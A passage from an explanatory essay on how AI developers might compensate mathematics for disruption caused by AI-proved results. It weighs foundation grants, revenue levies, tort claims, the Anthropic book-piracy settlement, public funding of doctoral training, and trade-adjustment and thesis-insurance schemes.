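The foundation can do less about companies' influence over which subjects mathematicians study. If the money is for understanding AI-generated results, companies steer mathematicians towards certain problems by solving them. A specialist in an area that OpenAI ignored may find it harder to get a workshop funded than one in an area where OpenAI produced many results. AGMAI's proposal has the same weakness because it ties the amount of support to the developers' output. Letting the foundation spend part of the money on mathematics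 unrelated to AI would reduce the problem, but the companies would then be paying for something other than the damage they did.

### A levy instead of a gift

A government could require developers to pay, so that they couldn't stop giving. There are precedents in other industries. Since the 1960s, German law has required makers of recording equipment to pay a fee because people use the equipment to copy music. Collecting societies pass the money on to musicians and authors, without anyone having to trace each copy. The US government has financed a fund for cleaning up oil spills mainly with a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil.

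A levy on developers would come closest to a Pigouvian tax if it were charged per manuscript. At 40 hours per manuscript and $60 an hour, the charge would be $2,400. OpenAI would gladly pay that for the zeta theorem, but it might hesitate over a minor result that nobody would miss. The charge could be lower for papers that an independent body judged to have a readable introduction and proper citations. But a company could pay less by combining several papers into one, or avoid the charge by keeping its proofs secret. AGMAI wants significant results released as soon as possible, so taxing publication seems perverse.

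A levy on revenue avoids this problem, because a company would pay the same whether it published or not. A rate of 0.1% would raise $10 million for every $10 billion of revenue. The levy would also reach the many subscribers who send their own AI-written papers to journals and arXiv, since the developer would presumably pass on some of the cost in its prices. But it wouldn't reward a company for citing sources or consulting anyone.

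The two could be combined, with a small levy on revenue and a rebate for developers that follow AGMAI's rules. Someone would still have to decide which fields get the money. Mathematicians have famous representatives and an established foundation to receive it. Volunteer code-breakers and game decompilers have neither, so a fund that paid whoever complained most effectively would probably miss them.

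### Could mathematicians sue?

Courts can also make someone pay for harm, but they rarely do so for the kind of harm a disruptive model does to a field. If someone's carelessness costs a person money without injuring her or damaging her property, she generally can't recover the loss, which lawyers call *pure economic loss*. In an English case from 1972, workmen cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches the factory had no power to melt.

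Judges worry that such liability would have no clear limit. If OpenAI were liable to a student for solving her problem, it might also be liable to her adviser, her co-authors and the publisher of a book she planned to write. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

A federal appeals court made an exception in 1974 for commercial fishermen who had sued for their lost catch after a 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara. The fishermen didn't own the fish, but the court decided they could claim their lost profits because the oil companies should have foreseen the harm to people who made their living from the sea. A lawyer might compare the fish to Tao's shared stock of good problems, since mathematicians don't own open problems either, but this would be an ambitious argument.

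The comparison with oil spills would probably fail, because a proof gives everyone the answer, while the oil killed fish that nobody could then eat. A mathematician would also have to show that she would have solved the problem herself, and put a monetary value on the credit she lost. Legislatures could create a new right to compensation, as the US Congress later did for people who lose income because of oil spills. Under existing law, a claim is more likely to succeed when a company has broken a promise about confidential data or copied something that belongs to someone else.

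### $1.5 billion for pirated books

The largest payment so far came from claims over copying. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (November 2026). The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

At first sight, this looks like a model for paying a field for what it put into AI. According to the Leiden Declaration, as quoted by The Next Web, companies obtained much of their training data by exploiting licences not written with AI in mind, or by violating copyright. Collas thinks the most valuable input is mathematics that people have digested and explained. Reading this material doesn't use it up, but the supply will dry up if fewer people have the jobs and training to write it.

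The settlement doesn't go that far. The judge had ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, and Anthropic's legal problem was downloading copies from pirate libraries. A company that buys one copy of every textbook could avoid a similar bill. The settlement also covered only books whose owners had registered their copyright in time, and few mathematicians register their research papers.

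A deeper difficulty is that copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the idea. In 1879 the US Supreme Court decided that the copyright in a book about a new bookkeeping method didn't stop other people from using the method. Likewise, if a model applied Roman Sauer's favourite technique to a hundred new problems, he may deserve a citation each time, but copyright law wouldn't entitle him to payment.

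Even when companies pay for text, the money may not reach the people who wrote it. In 2024 the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis reported an initial payment of $10 million from Microsoft for access to its material, and some authors complained that nobody had asked them. Contracts with individuals may work better. Collas has heard from practitioners that AI companies commissioned mathematicians to write new material after getting disappointing results from published papers and online forums. This is a fair way to pay people for their work, but it mainly helps the few whom the companies hire, and it makes the next model stronger.

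### Who pays for the next mathematicians?

None of these payments gives a student much reason to start a doctorate. Ranade (2026), who teaches electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, argues in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* that the greatest danger lies in students losing that incentive. The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, a student came to her office hours and asked to talk about it because "I really need some therapy." Many undergraduates from her lab who would once have applied for doctorates now prefer to go straight to industry.

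Ranade expects mathematics to survive but is more worried about ordinary mathematicians. She argues that even a society that wanted only the greatest mathematicians would have to train tens of thousands of students to find them, just as it needs neighbourhood and school teams to produce basketball stars. She gives herself as an example. As a teenager she trained for the International Mathematical Olympiad and didn't make the team, but her parents let her spend years on difficult problems because mathematics was a safe subject that led to a good job.

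A *public good*, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Markets supply too little of it because people can benefit without paying. Ranade thinks a society's intellectual culture is a public good. Everyone, including people who can't follow a model's argument themselves, is safer if plenty of others can tell whether it makes sense. But each student pays for her own training. Until recently, employers covered that cost without meaning to, because they wanted people who could think. If they start paying for AI models instead, too few students will train unless somebody else pays them.

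This is a strong argument for public money, but the basketball comparison is imperfect, because children who never turn professional have usually enjoyed the game and lost little, while a doctorate takes five years or more. If the jobs have gone, recruiting thousands of students to find a few great ones is unfair to the rest. Ranade sees this, and first asks how to make sure that jobs exist. A government that accepted her argument would have to fund teaching and research posts as well as scholarships.

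The sums would be much larger than the current pledges. At $40,000 a year each, the $15 million would support 75 doctoral students for five years. American universities award about 2,000 doctorates in the mathematical sciences every year, and the National Science Foundation spent roughly $250 million a year on mathematics in the early 2020s.

It is hard to say how much a government should spend. Collas mentions a study that credited the mathematical sciences with £495 billion of Britain's economic output in 2023, but he warns that such studies measure the activity that mathematics makes possible, so they can't be used to work out what one more mathematician is worth. Taxpayers shouldn't necessarily pay for everything. Checking a company's papers is a cost of that company's business, whereas training people to think benefits everybody and would be worth funding even if OpenAI had never published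 a theorem.

### What happened to workers who lost out to imports

Governments sometimes help people who lose to better competitors, even though economic theory doesn't require it. The longest-running example is US Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid for retraining and gave workers an income while they studied. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let it lapse.

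The evidence on whether it worked is mixed. In an evaluation for the Department of Labor, Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that the participants were still earning less four years later. Benjamin Hyman (2018) made a better comparison by using the fact that some government investigators approved many more applications than others, so whether a borderline group of workers got help depended largely on who handled the case. He found that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although their advantage had faded by the end.

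The programme also reached few of the people who needed it. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) found that in places whose industries competed with Chinese imports, spending on disability and medical benefits rose far more than spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance. Groups of workers had to apply and prove that they had lost their jobs because of trade. A mathematician whom no university hires would find that even harder, because she can't point to a job that she lost.

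Wage insurance, one part of the programme, looks more promising. When workers over 50 took a new job at lower pay, it made up half the difference for up to two years, within a limit. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the scheme probably paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments.

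Wage insurance wouldn't suit most young mathematicians. A student has little pay to insure, and someone who leaves a postdoc for a software company may well earn more. She has lost the work she wanted to do, which is harder to replace with money.

A closer equivalent would be insurance for thesis topics. A student could register her problem with her department, and if an AI model solved it, she would get an extra year of funding to finish something else. If a third of the problems in the October release had each had a student working on them, a year's funding at $40,000 for each of those 124 students would cost just under $5 million, about the same as OpenAI's pledge. The scheme would need rules to stop people registering problems they expected a model to solve, and it wouldn't create any jobs for students once they finished their degrees. But it would pay the people who lost most, and a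 foundation could start it without waiting for a new law.
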